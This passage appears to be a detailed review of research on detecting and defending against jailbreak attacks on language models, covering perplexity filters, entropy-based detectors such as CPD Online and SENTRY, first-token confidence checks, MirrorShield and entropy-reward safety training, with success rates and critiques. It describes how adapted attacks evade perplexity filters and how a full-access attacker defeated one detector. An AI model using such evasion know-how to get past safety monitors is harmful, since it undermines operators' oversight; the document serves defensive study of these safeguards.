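They then ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. GCG and PRS, a random-search method, normally produce gibberish. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST are designed to take fluency into account. The table gives average success rates without the filter, with the filter and an unchanged attack, and with an attack adapted to satisfy the limit.

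| Attack | No filter | Filter, unchanged attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the results for the ten models; the paper prints 9%, which doesn't match them.

The middle column shows that the filter completely stops PRS, the strongest attack, when the attacks are unchanged. After adaptation, PRS is again by far the strongest, and GCG is still ahead of the three methods designed for fluency. Testing only the unchanged attacks would have ranked PRS last and led an operator to worry about the wrong methods. Jain and colleagues had found a steep trade-off between fluency and success in their own adapted attack, even on the weakly protected Vicuna. Boreiko and colleagues think that result created a false sense of security.

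The suffixes remained unreadable even when they satisfied the limit. On Llama-2-7B, adaptation reduced the median bigram perplexity of PRS suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. Llama 2's own perplexity for the same text, over eight-token windows, fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, which is still far above the score of ordinary prose. The experiment therefore shows how much strange text a permissive filter lets through, rather than how well fluent attacks perform. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-perplexity jailbreaks, which are closer to ordinary text, can evade perplexity filters on several safety-trained models.

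Unadapted PRS relied heavily against Llama-2-7B on pairs that never occur in the trillion tokens, but it used more common pairs against the newer Llama-3.1-8B, even without a filter. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the newer model's developers had trained it on gibberish attacks. If so, safety training pushes attackers towards ordinary text, and perplexity filters become less useful as models improve.

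### The cost of the limit to attackers and users

On the first 50 requests, unrestricted PRS succeeded 90% of the time against Llama-2-7B, and a typical attack needed 3.4 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the bigram limit, the success rate was 62% and a typical attack needed 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 50% more. When the limit instead used Llama 2's windowed perplexity, the success rate was again 62%, but a typical attack needed 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, almost seven times as many as the unrestricted attack.

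Boreiko and colleagues argue that the limit requiring more computation to attack makes a model look safer without making it safer. With a fixed amount of computation, the attack would appear to fail more often, though it succeeds equally often once it has enough. This is right as a point about measuring security. An operator may still be glad to make attacks require seven times as much computation, which was Jain and colleagues' argument for the filter, but that won't stop a determined attacker for long. The computation figures also exclude the reusable work of finding the templates and suffixes that PRS starts from.

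A stricter threshold does help. With one that 95% of natural text passes, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But this threshold also rejects about one in twenty ordinary English texts, and the rate for other languages may be much higher. To test this, Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into twelve languages and applied the original, permissive threshold.

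| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Korean | 0% |
| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0% |
| German | 29.0% | | |

Every row contains the same requests in a different language, so the harm is constant. The filter rejects one English request in 300 and two-thirds of the Finnish ones. Boreiko and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar, because languages such as Finnish build many forms of each word. Grammar can't be the whole explanation, since Russian also has many word forms and almost all the Russian requests passed. The four other languages with rejection rates of 1% or less all use a non-Latin script. The tokenizer may split such scripts into very small pieces that follow one another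 predictably. The filter in *SoK* also passed all 315 Bengali prompts.

### A detector for sustained rises in entropy

CPD Online, the detector in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looks for a change in token entropy partway through a prompt instead of an unusual total. CPD stands for change-point detection, a family of methods engineers have used since the 1950s to detect shifts in a steady process. The detector computes entropy while the model reads the prompt, before it generates an answer.

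An optimised suffix is expected to raise this entropy and keep it high. A search for text that is both effective and fluent needs a choice of tokens, and it has the most choice at positions where many tokens are plausible. On this account, high entropy is a sign of the search. The paper also states that user inputs resemble the system prompt in entropy "whether normal or malicious", so the detector's inventors don't expect it to flag a harmful request without an optimised suffix.

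Typical entropy varies between models and services, so the detector needs a baseline. It takes this from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every conversation. From the entropies of those tokens it computes the median, m, and a measure of spread, s. The spread is 1.4826 times the median distance from m, a constant that makes s comparable to a standard deviation. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline. Each user token then gets a standardised entropy:

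zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s

If the system prompt had five tokens, with entropies of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 nats, the median would be 2. The distances from the median would be 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Their median is 1, so s would be 1.48. A user token with an entropy of 3.5 nats would score (3.5 − 2) / 1.48, or about 1.

The detector adds these scores in a running total that can't fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

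The total starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold, h. The constant k, called the slack, is zero in the main experiments. Suppose that h is 4 and a suffix begins at the seventh token of a prompt:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised entropy | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
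| Running total | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The third token has the highest entropy in the prompt but does not trigger an alarm, because the next two tokens bring the total back to zero. No suffix token scores above 1.5, but together they push the total past the threshold at the tenth token. The detector estimates that the suffix began just after the total was last zero. That was at token 5, so the estimate is token 6, which is one token too early.

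Real thresholds are higher. The conference poster shows a threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B, so a suffix whose tokens average one unit above the baseline would need 44 tokens to set off the alarm. A 20-token GCG suffix would need to average about 2.2 units above the baseline.

### Results on prompts matched for perplexity

The main benchmark contains 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by a suffix. They come from GCG (200), AutoDAN (200), AdvPrompter (312), BEAST (100) and AutoDAN-HGA (200), which is a separate method from AutoDAN. The benchmark also contains 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them questions in many languages and half English-style instructions. The researchers chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity distribution of three of the fluent attack methods.

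Overall perplexity has an AUROC of 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B and between 0.49 and 0.51 on the five other models. Matching on perplexity guarantees a result near 0.5, so these scores are not new evidence against perplexity filters. CPD Online has an AUROC of 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B, and the matching rules out the explanation that it succeeds because attacks are less predictable overall.

The paper also uses the F1 score, which penalises missed attacks and false positives equally:

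F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

A detector that flags every prompt scores 0.67 when attacks and harmless prompts are equally common, so a useful detector must score higher. The researchers chose each threshold using four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they tried windowed perplexity with five window sizes and kept the best size for each model.

| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | CPD Online, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CPD Online, AUROC |
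|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

According to the abstract, CPD Online improves F1 on all six models, but the poster shows 0.77 for both CPD Online and the windowed filter on Vicuna-7B. The unrounded difference is 0.001, while CPD Online's score on that model varies by about 0.08 between the five parts of the data, so the two methods are tied on F1. The windowed filter is ahead on AUROC. The F1 margins on Vicuna-13B and the two Qwen models are also smaller than the variation between parts. The improvement is clearly larger than that variation only on the two LLaMA-2 models.

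In another experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers replaced entropy with surprisal, the quantity used to calculate perplexity, but kept the running total. This separates the effect of the signal from the effect of how it is added up.

| Signal | Running total, F1 | Single highest token, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The running total adds 12 to 14 points with either signal, and surprisal beats entropy in both comparisons. The paper acknowledges this but keeps entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. Surprisal's advantage is the paper's most informative result about what these detectors respond to. The model's uncertainty about the next token gives some information about fluent suffixes, but its failure to predict the suffix gives more. This agrees with the earlier analysis of GCG prompts under GPT-2, in which surprisal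 doubled in the suffix while entropy hardly changed.

Length may also contribute, because the researchers matched the harmless prompts for perplexity but not for length, and a longer prompt gives the running total more chances to reach a high value. Setting the slack to −0.5 raised F1 on every model, for example to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. This setting adds half a unit for every token, whatever its entropy, so it raises the total more for longer prompts. Comparing the attacks with harmless prompts of the same length would show how much length matters.

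High perplexity in harmless text has little effect on the detector's performance. When the researchers chose harmless prompts with three times the perplexity, its average F1 over the six models stayed at about 0.82, while that of windowed perplexity fell from 0.77 to 0.74. They adjusted the thresholds for each condition, which an operator could do only with a sample of current traffic. In a smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, with 724 attacks and 790 perplexity-matched harmless prompts, CPD Online caught 84% of the attacks. It also flagged 29% of the harmless prompts, and windowed perplexity flagged 37%, so a service could not use either method to block users.

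### Unseen attacks and the position of the suffix

A threshold tuned on five attack families may not suit a sixth. To test this, the researchers left out one family at a time, chose the threshold using the others, and measured performance on the one left out. With the standard slack, CPD Online lost its advantage over windowed perplexity. Its average F1 scores in three versions of the test were 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47, against 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48 for windowed perplexity.

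These scores look much worse than the earlier ones partly because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks among about a thousand harmless prompts. In a test with 200 attacks, flagging every prompt would score 0.28. The comparison also favours windowed perplexity, since the researchers picked its best window size for each test after seeing the results. AUROC stayed close to 0.9 for both methods when the slack was −0.5, so the ranking carries over to new attacks better than the threshold does. The paper's claim that unseen families show the same trend holds only in that non-standard setting, where CPD Online leads by 0.02 or 0.03.

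The detector also shows which part of a prompt is suspicious. Of the LLaMA-2-7B prompts it flagged, 79.6% were attacks, and in all of these the alarm came inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless. With windowed perplexity, between 17% and 46% of the flagged prompts had alarms only inside the suffix, depending on window size, and between 34% and 45% were harmless.

The difference in false alarms is a real advantage. The rest is partly due to how alarms are counted, because a window that covers the last words of the request and the first words of the suffix doesn't count as inside the suffix. A running total also tends to raise the alarm late because it needs time to build up. These percentages describe where the alarm came, not how accurately the detector estimates the suffix's first token.

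### Screening prompts for a guard model

An error rate too high for blocking prompts may be acceptable for choosing which ones to check further. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, took about half a second per prompt in the researchers' tests. CPD Online reuses calculations that the chatbot makes anyway, so an operator could run it on every prompt and use Llama Guard only on those that score above a threshold.

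The researchers simulated this with 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks with suffixes. The abstract and the plain-language summary on the conference site report that the gate saves 17–22% of guard calls, while the poster reports 33.8–42.2%. Both ranges come from the same experiment at different thresholds. The lower figures, 16.7% for the second version of Llama Guard and 22.3% for the first, use the threshold with the highest F1. The higher figures use the threshold that saves the most calls while F1 stays the same to two decimal places. With the threshold chosen the second way, a gate based on windowed perplexity saves 13.5% and 18.2%.

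The gate slightly reduced protection, though the rounded F1 scores don't show it. The first version of Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks on its own and 82% with the gate at the higher-saving threshold, or about 20 fewer attacks. The rounded F1 stayed the same because the gate also removed some of the guard's false positives. The researchers chose both thresholds using results from these same prompts, so the savings might be smaller on a new set.

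A more serious problem is that every attack in the simulation had an optimised suffix. If plain harmful requests have ordinary entropy, as the paper expects, many of them would fall below the threshold. The gate would then save computation partly by letting these requests skip the guard, even though they are the ones the guard recognises best. The summary describes the traffic as realistic, and the paper justifies the 4.2% by citing logs in which 3–10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. But that range covers harmful content of every kind, not just machine-optimised suffixes.

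### An attacker who knows about the detector

The paper does not test CPD Online against an attack designed to evade it, and as of early December 2026 nobody else appears to have published such a test. Some of the paper's GCG suffixes were optimised against Llama Guard, and several of its other attack methods are designed for low perplexity, but none is designed to keep entropy near the baseline. The paper acknowledges in its impact statement that attackers may try to design suffixes with smaller entropy shifts, and it recommends combining the detector with classifiers that assess meaning.

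The detector would probably be much less effective against attacks adapted to evade it, since the Purple Problem's filter and the bigram limit both lost most of their effect once researchers adapted the attacks. Entropy might be harder to control than perplexity, because it depends on every token the model could have expected next, not only the one the attacker chose. But an attacker could still try to keep any rise in entropy too small or too brief to reach the detector's threshold. The detector also covers only suffixes at the end of a user's message, and the researchers did not test it on harmful text at the beginning of a prompt or in a web page that the model retrieves.

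## Experiments that measure uncertainty in a single answer

An attacker chooses every word of a prompt but can only influence the answer, so several detectors score the answer's token probabilities, often for only the first few tokens. In models with strong safety training, answers to successful jailbreaks tend to be less confident than answers to plain harmful requests, which the model refuses with a stock phrase. In models with weaker training, this difference can shrink or reverse, and a detector that flags low-confidence answers then misses the harmful ones.

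### How SENTRY scores ten tokens

SENTRY, the detector that Rubenbauer and colleagues built, lets the model generate ten tokens and computes a weighted average of their surprisal:

score = Σ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i of the answer. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that matter more to the meaning. The program estimates how much each token matters using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their unweighted average surprisal is 0.40. If deleting the second token changes the meaning three times as much as deleting the first, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 0.55.

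SENTRY turns off random sampling, so the model always produces its most probable token. A high score therefore means that even the most probable tokens had modest probabilities. The exponential of the negative score gives a typical probability for the chosen tokens, which is 86% for a score of 0.15 and 64% for a score of 0.44.

Longer answers widened the gap between jailbreaks and harmless prompts only slightly. On Llama 3 8B, the gap was 0.29 with ten tokens and 0.32 with 250. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not go below ten tokens because the keyword search they used to recognise refusals stopped working on shorter answers.

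The experiment used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks on each of eight open models. The table gives the mean of the middle half of the scores in each group. A request counts as answered if a keyword search found no refusal phrase in the response.

| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreaks | Plain harmful answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
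| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |

### Confident refusals and confident compliance

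Llama 3 8B refused every openly harmful request, and those requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones. On Llama 2 they had by far the lowest scores, at 0.01, so the model gave about 99% probability to each token of its refusal. These low scores reflect confident use of stock refusal phrases, so a low score can't show that a request is safe.

Falcon3 provides the best evidence that the score depends on the answer and not just on strange wording in the prompt. It received the same kind of odd-looking jailbreaks as most of the other models, but none worked. Those jailbreaks scored 0.09, well below the score for its harmless prompts.

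Vicuna 13B, by contrast, answered 86% of the plain harmful requests and 96% of the jailbreaks, and its answers to the jailbreaks had the lowest uncertainty scores of the three groups. A quarter of them scored 0.03 or less, which means the model gave its chosen tokens a typical probability of 97% or more in those answers. Fewer than a quarter of the jailbreaks exceeded SENTRY's threshold of 0.26 for Vicuna, so a jailbreak was no more likely to trigger an alarm than a harmless prompt.

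Vicuna, Mistral and the DeepSeek model answered most plain harmful requests, and their uncertainty scores were only 0.02 to 0.04 higher on those requests than on harmless prompts. Giving harmful help did not by itself make the models noticeably less certain. But the success rates for these three models are doubtful, because Mistral and Vicuna have no standard refusal phrase for a keyword search to find, and the DeepSeek model normally writes out its reasoning first, so any refusal may come after the first ten tokens.

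Rubenbauer and colleagues expect the signal only after safety training, so they argue that testing poorly trained models isn't meaningful. That is a fair limit on their claim for SENTRY, but an operator most needs a second line of defence where safety training has failed. Even a well-trained model may have topics that its training missed. On such a topic it might behave like Vicuna, and the operator couldn't tell from the score.

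### What the threshold flags

SENTRY flags any answer that scores above the 75th percentile for harmless prompts. This threshold can be set without examples of attacks, but by definition it flags a quarter of harmless prompts.

The rate could be higher on other traffic. For Llama 3 8B, the 50 harmless prompts gave a threshold of 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues later scored 2,000 prompts from a public collection of harmless conversations, leaving out any the model had refused, and these averaged 0.24. The original threshold would probably have flagged more than half of them. The paper presents this comparison as evidence that 50 prompts generalise fairly well, but the result shows that an operator would have to set a new threshold for each kind of traffic.

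The 50 harmless prompts were also easy to tell from attacks. Another language model wrote them on creative, educational and technical subjects, with the stated aim of establishing "clear, discernible boundaries" between the groups. A second experiment used 200 prompts of each kind from XSTest, a collection whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. SENTRY's F1 score for successful jailbreaks was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the four Llama models and 0.80 on Mistral, but 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. So for most models, the detector did not depend on the two groups having obviously different topics.

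Neither experiment put harmless requests into the jailbreak format. Each model's jailbreaks shared one template, which had unusual formatting and instructions about how to answer, and only the harmful request inside it changed. A model that follows odd instructions may begin its answer in an unfamiliar way whether or not the request is harmful. On the DeepSeek model, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81. The most likely explanation is that the model began at least half of these answers with the same ten tokens, which would mean SENTRY was scoring the same text each time.

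The labels add further uncertainty. Some jailbreaks make a model open with a compliant sentence before it refuses, so Rubenbauer and colleagues designed their keyword search to cover the first two sentences, but ten tokens may not reach the second. When they read the answers to the jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B themselves, they counted 47 successes out of 50, while the keyword search counted 50. This error is small but could be larger on models with less predictable refusals.

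### Comparison with Llama Guard and an unweighted score

The comparison on the original 150 prompts included the unweighted average surprisal and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's guard model. Each cell of the table gives precision (the share of flagged answers that were real attacks) followed by recall (the share of attacks caught).

| Model | SENTRY | Llama Guard 3 1B | Unweighted surprisal |
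|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.02 | 0.76 / 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.83 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

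SENTRY caught nearly every attack on the Llama models, where Llama Guard caught at most half. But Llama Guard classifies text by its content, and here it was given only the first ten tokens of each answer. The result shows that surprisal is useful very early in an answer, but not that SENTRY would beat a guard model given the whole answer, or even the first paragraph. Llama Guard also had higher precision on six of the seven models and was far better on Vicuna.

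The weights helped on most models. They raised precision without lowering recall on the three Llama 3 models, but made no difference on Llama 2 and reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.33 on Vicuna. The unweighted score caught nothing on the DeepSeek model, an all-or-nothing result one would expect if most of the jailbroken answers began identically.

The figures for Mistral, Vicuna and the DeepSeek model make sense only if the attacks include plain harmful requests that the model answered. Otherwise there would be fewer false positives than the 12 or 13 harmless prompts that the threshold must flag. On that reading, the DeepSeek model answered 97 harmful prompts and SENTRY caught about 66. If those included all 50 jailbreaks, SENTRY caught only about 16 of the 47 plain requests. It would then have flagged a third of the plain requests and a quarter of the harmless prompts, which means it detected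 the jailbreak template well but could hardly detect harmful compliance.

### Confidence in the first token

Other detectors use even less of the answer. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, found that the entropy of the first token was higher for successful attacks than for harmless prompts. Harmless prompts usually left one or two likely candidates for that token, fewer than attacks did. Their detector gives a classifier the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions, rather than entropy alone. The classifier is trained on examples of attacks and harmless prompts, so it can use any regular difference between the groups, including unusual confidence. Its success would therefore not show that attacks make a model less certain.

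In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) flag a prompt if the probability of the most likely first token of the model's answer is below a threshold. They also put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of every prompt and divide the model's raw scores (logits) by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

Dividing the logits can change which of two prompts the model appears more confident on. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three candidate tokens have logits of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt and 10, 8 and 8 for another. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, but after division by 2 they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The division reduces confidence more when the top token has several serious alternatives, and Chen and colleagues report that jailbreaks tend to produce this pattern.

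The tests compared successful jailbreaks with harmless conversations, reasoning problems and language exercises. The table gives AUROC for AutoDAN prompts and for hand-written jailbreaks that create a conflict between helpfulness and safety. All the figures include the division.

| Model | AutoDAN, no instruction | AutoDAN, instruction | Hand-written, no instruction | Hand-written, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
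| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Without the instruction, low confidence identifies jailbreaks well on Llama 2 but very poorly on Vicuna. On Vicuna 13B, the model was more confident at the start of the jailbroken answer than at the start of the harmless one in about 95% of pairs. Flagging high confidence instead would have scored 0.95 on these prompts, slightly better than the finished detector. SENTRY's results on Vicuna 13B show the same reversal with different attacks and a different score, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. Flagging high confidence would fail badly on Llama 2, so an operator would need examples of successful attacks to know which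 rule suits a model.

The instruction fixes the direction on Vicuna but also changes what the detector measures. According to Chen and colleagues, a harmless prompt lets the model attend to the instruction, which raises its confidence, while a jailbreak takes up most of the model's attention, so the instruction has less effect. If so, the detector measures how much a prompt reduces the model's attention to other text. That may be a useful sign of a jailbreak, but a plain harmful request need not have this effect, and the experiment did not test any. The instruction's content mattered little, since "Let's think step by step." worked about as well on Llama 2 as a sentence about safety.

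A further version replaces the written instruction with a learned one, trained so that known jailbreaks produce low confidence and harmless prompts produce high confidence. AUROC for AutoDAN prompts rises to between 0.97 and 1.00 on the three smaller models, and also improves for a type of attack absent from the training data. Confidence is then the output of a trained classifier, so a low value no longer indicates uncertainty that was already in the model.

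The method adds almost no running time, taking 396 seconds instead of 394 on harmless prompts. Its false positive rate on the AutoDAN test was between 10% and 44%, depending on the model, which is too high for blocking prompts. Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that took the detector into account. An attacker with full access to Vicuna 7B reduced AUROC to 0.48, no better than guessing. Attacks built against the detector on other models transferred poorly and left AUROC at about 0.9. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detector secret, which would be hard with an open model.

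### Low uncertainty as the warning sign

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, use the opposite rule, treating low uncertainty as a sign of harm. Their defence changes the prompt slightly several times, collects the answers and computes uncertainty as one minus the answers' average similarity. This is closer to repeated sampling than to a measurement of one answer. Across a varied set of prompts, uncertainty fell as harmfulness rose (a correlation of −0.86), with harmfulness scored by Google's Perspective API, a tool for detecting toxic text. They suggest that harmful requests use specific, unambiguous language.

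LightDefense uses the score to decide how strongly to push the first three tokens of the answer towards a refusal. If the uncertainty U is above 0.6, it does nothing. Otherwise the strength is:

strength = 4 × exp(0.6 − U)

The strength is 4 at the threshold and about 7.3 when U is zero. Most of the adaptation therefore comes from turning the defence on or off, and the exact uncertainty of a flagged prompt matters less.

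On Vicuna, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 92% to 4%, while the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered fell only from 97.8% to 96.2%. When the defence used the same strength for every prompt, the model answered only 62.2% of the harmless prompts. This is better evidence than the correlation, because many of XSTest's harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, and the model still answered most of them when the uncertainty score set the strength. The paper's own example is less convincing. It compares a request about fake news that ends in a gibberish suffix (uncertainty 0.32) with a harmless request about news that has no suffix (0.76), so the suffix could explain the difference as easily as the harm could.

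Low uncertainty can also have different causes in the two models Yang and colleagues tested. Llama 2 refuses most harmful requests, even many jailbreaks, and a standard refusal changes little when the prompt is changed. Vicuna gave harmful help in most of the attacks, and the first-token results suggest that it does so confidently. A rule that flags consistent answers covers both cases, but on Llama 2 many of its alarms would be for requests the model would refuse anyway.

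### Comparing a prompt with harmless copies

A threshold on uncertainty has to suit poems, code and questions of fact alike. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorShield*, avoid this by giving each prompt its own standard of comparison. A separate language model writes "mirrors", which are harmless texts with about the same length and sentence structure as the prompt. The detector then compares attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the other tokens as it processes each token of a text. It computes the ratio:

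ratio = |difference between two mirrors| / |difference between the prompt and a mirror|

If the two mirrors differ by 0.20 and the prompt differs from a mirror by 0.22, the ratio is 0.91 and the defence treats the prompt as ordinary. If the prompt differs by 0.50, the ratio is 0.40. When the ratio is below about 0.8, the defence runs the model through a series of questions about the prompt, such as whether it involves sensitive topics, and simplifies the prompt before the model answers it.

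Averaged over ten attacks, the success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. The results on Vicuna are much better than SENTRY's, but Pu and colleagues measure attention entropy, which describes how the model processes the prompt. A model can spread its attention widely and still be certain of its answer. The ratio also uses absolute differences, so it can flag a prompt for unusually low or unusually high entropy, which means it detects deviation from similar text rather than uncertainty.

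Matching the sentence structure is a better control than SENTRY's everyday questions, and the defence depends on it. In the ablations, the defence stopped none of the attacks without the equal-length requirement, and the success rate of one attack on Vicuna rose from 2.8% to 43.7% without matching syntax. Pu and colleagues tested detection on only 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks, using Llama 2. Accuracy reached 97% at the best threshold, which they chose on those same prompts, and fell to 75% when they raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9.

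### Refusals compared with harmful answers

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a model's refusals with its harmful answers under attack, which none of the experiments above does. It compares the average token entropy of whole answers across 1,000 jailbreak attempts.

| Model | Safe answers | Harmful answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
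| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.37 |

The gap between harmful and safe answers has the same direction in all four models, but the two groups overlap a good deal. Shen and colleagues report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference any threshold could achieve between the share of harmful answers flagged and the share of safe answers flagged. It is 57 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and only 30 for Llama 3.2 3B. The average gap is useful for research, but a detector based on it would be weak.

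The paper concludes that models inherently "know" when they should refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals are short and formulaic, while harmful answers are long and specific. The token-level results fit this explanation. Refusal phrases such as "I cannot" had the lowest entropy, and words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "steps", had the highest, but those words can also appear in harmless instructions. The study has no harmless answers for comparison, so it shows that entropy separates refusing from helping, but not that it separates safe help from harmful help.

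### Low entropy as a training reward

Shen and colleagues then used the gap to train the models. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and each answer's reward is its average entropy with a minus sign. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the four:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two refusals have entropies of 0.4 and 0.5 and two harmful answers have entropies of 1.1 and 1.2. The advantages are about 1.13 and 0.85 for the refusals, and −0.85 and −1.13 for the harmful answers. The model learns to refuse, although nobody labelled any answer as safe. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits the change.

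Training on about 15,000 prompts raised the share of jailbreak attempts that the four models resisted from 82.8–95.6% to 98.7–100%, across 20 kinds of jailbreak. Their scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning stayed about the same or improved. Control experiments on two of the models support the link with entropy.

| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks resisted | Qwen2.5 3B, attacks resisted |
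|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Low perplexity | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| High entropy | 72.1% | 76.3% |

Random rewards had almost no effect, so extra training alone didn't cause the improvement. Rewarding high entropy made the models less safe, which is strong evidence that entropy and harmful compliance were connected in these models before the training. The protection was weaker against attacks built for the trained models. One random-search method still succeeded between 11% and 29% of the time on the Qwen models, though the resistance reported in the abstract is 89% or more even against adaptive attacks.

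The reward does not depend on whether an answer is harmful, however. If all four answers to a prompt give harmful help, the most confident of them still gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. With the numbers above, a harmful answer with an entropy of 0.4 would get the same 1.13 as the refusal did. The reward would then reinforce confident compliance just as it reinforced confident refusal. This could happen on a topic that safety training missed, after a jailbreak that removes the model's uncertainty, or across all topics in a model like Vicuna.

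Shen and colleagues answer part of this objection. Researchers who reward confidence in mathematics disagree about whether the model learns anything or only falls back on what is familiar. Shen and colleagues argue that falling back on the familiar is desirable for safety, because a well-trained model's familiar response to a dangerous request is to refuse. The argument is sound when that is true, but the method gives no protection when the familiar response is to help, and it cannot distinguish these cases.

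The experiments provide some evidence on each side. All four models failed on some attacks before training, and training removed most of those failures instead of making them permanent. Even Llama 3.2 3B, which had a small separation between safe and harmful answers, went from resisting 95.6% of attacks to resisting all of them. But all four models already resisted more than four-fifths of the attacks before training, so a group of four answers would usually have contained a refusal. The study did not train a model that mostly complied, and its averages over attacks cannot show whether the models became more confident in complying with the prompts that still succeeded.

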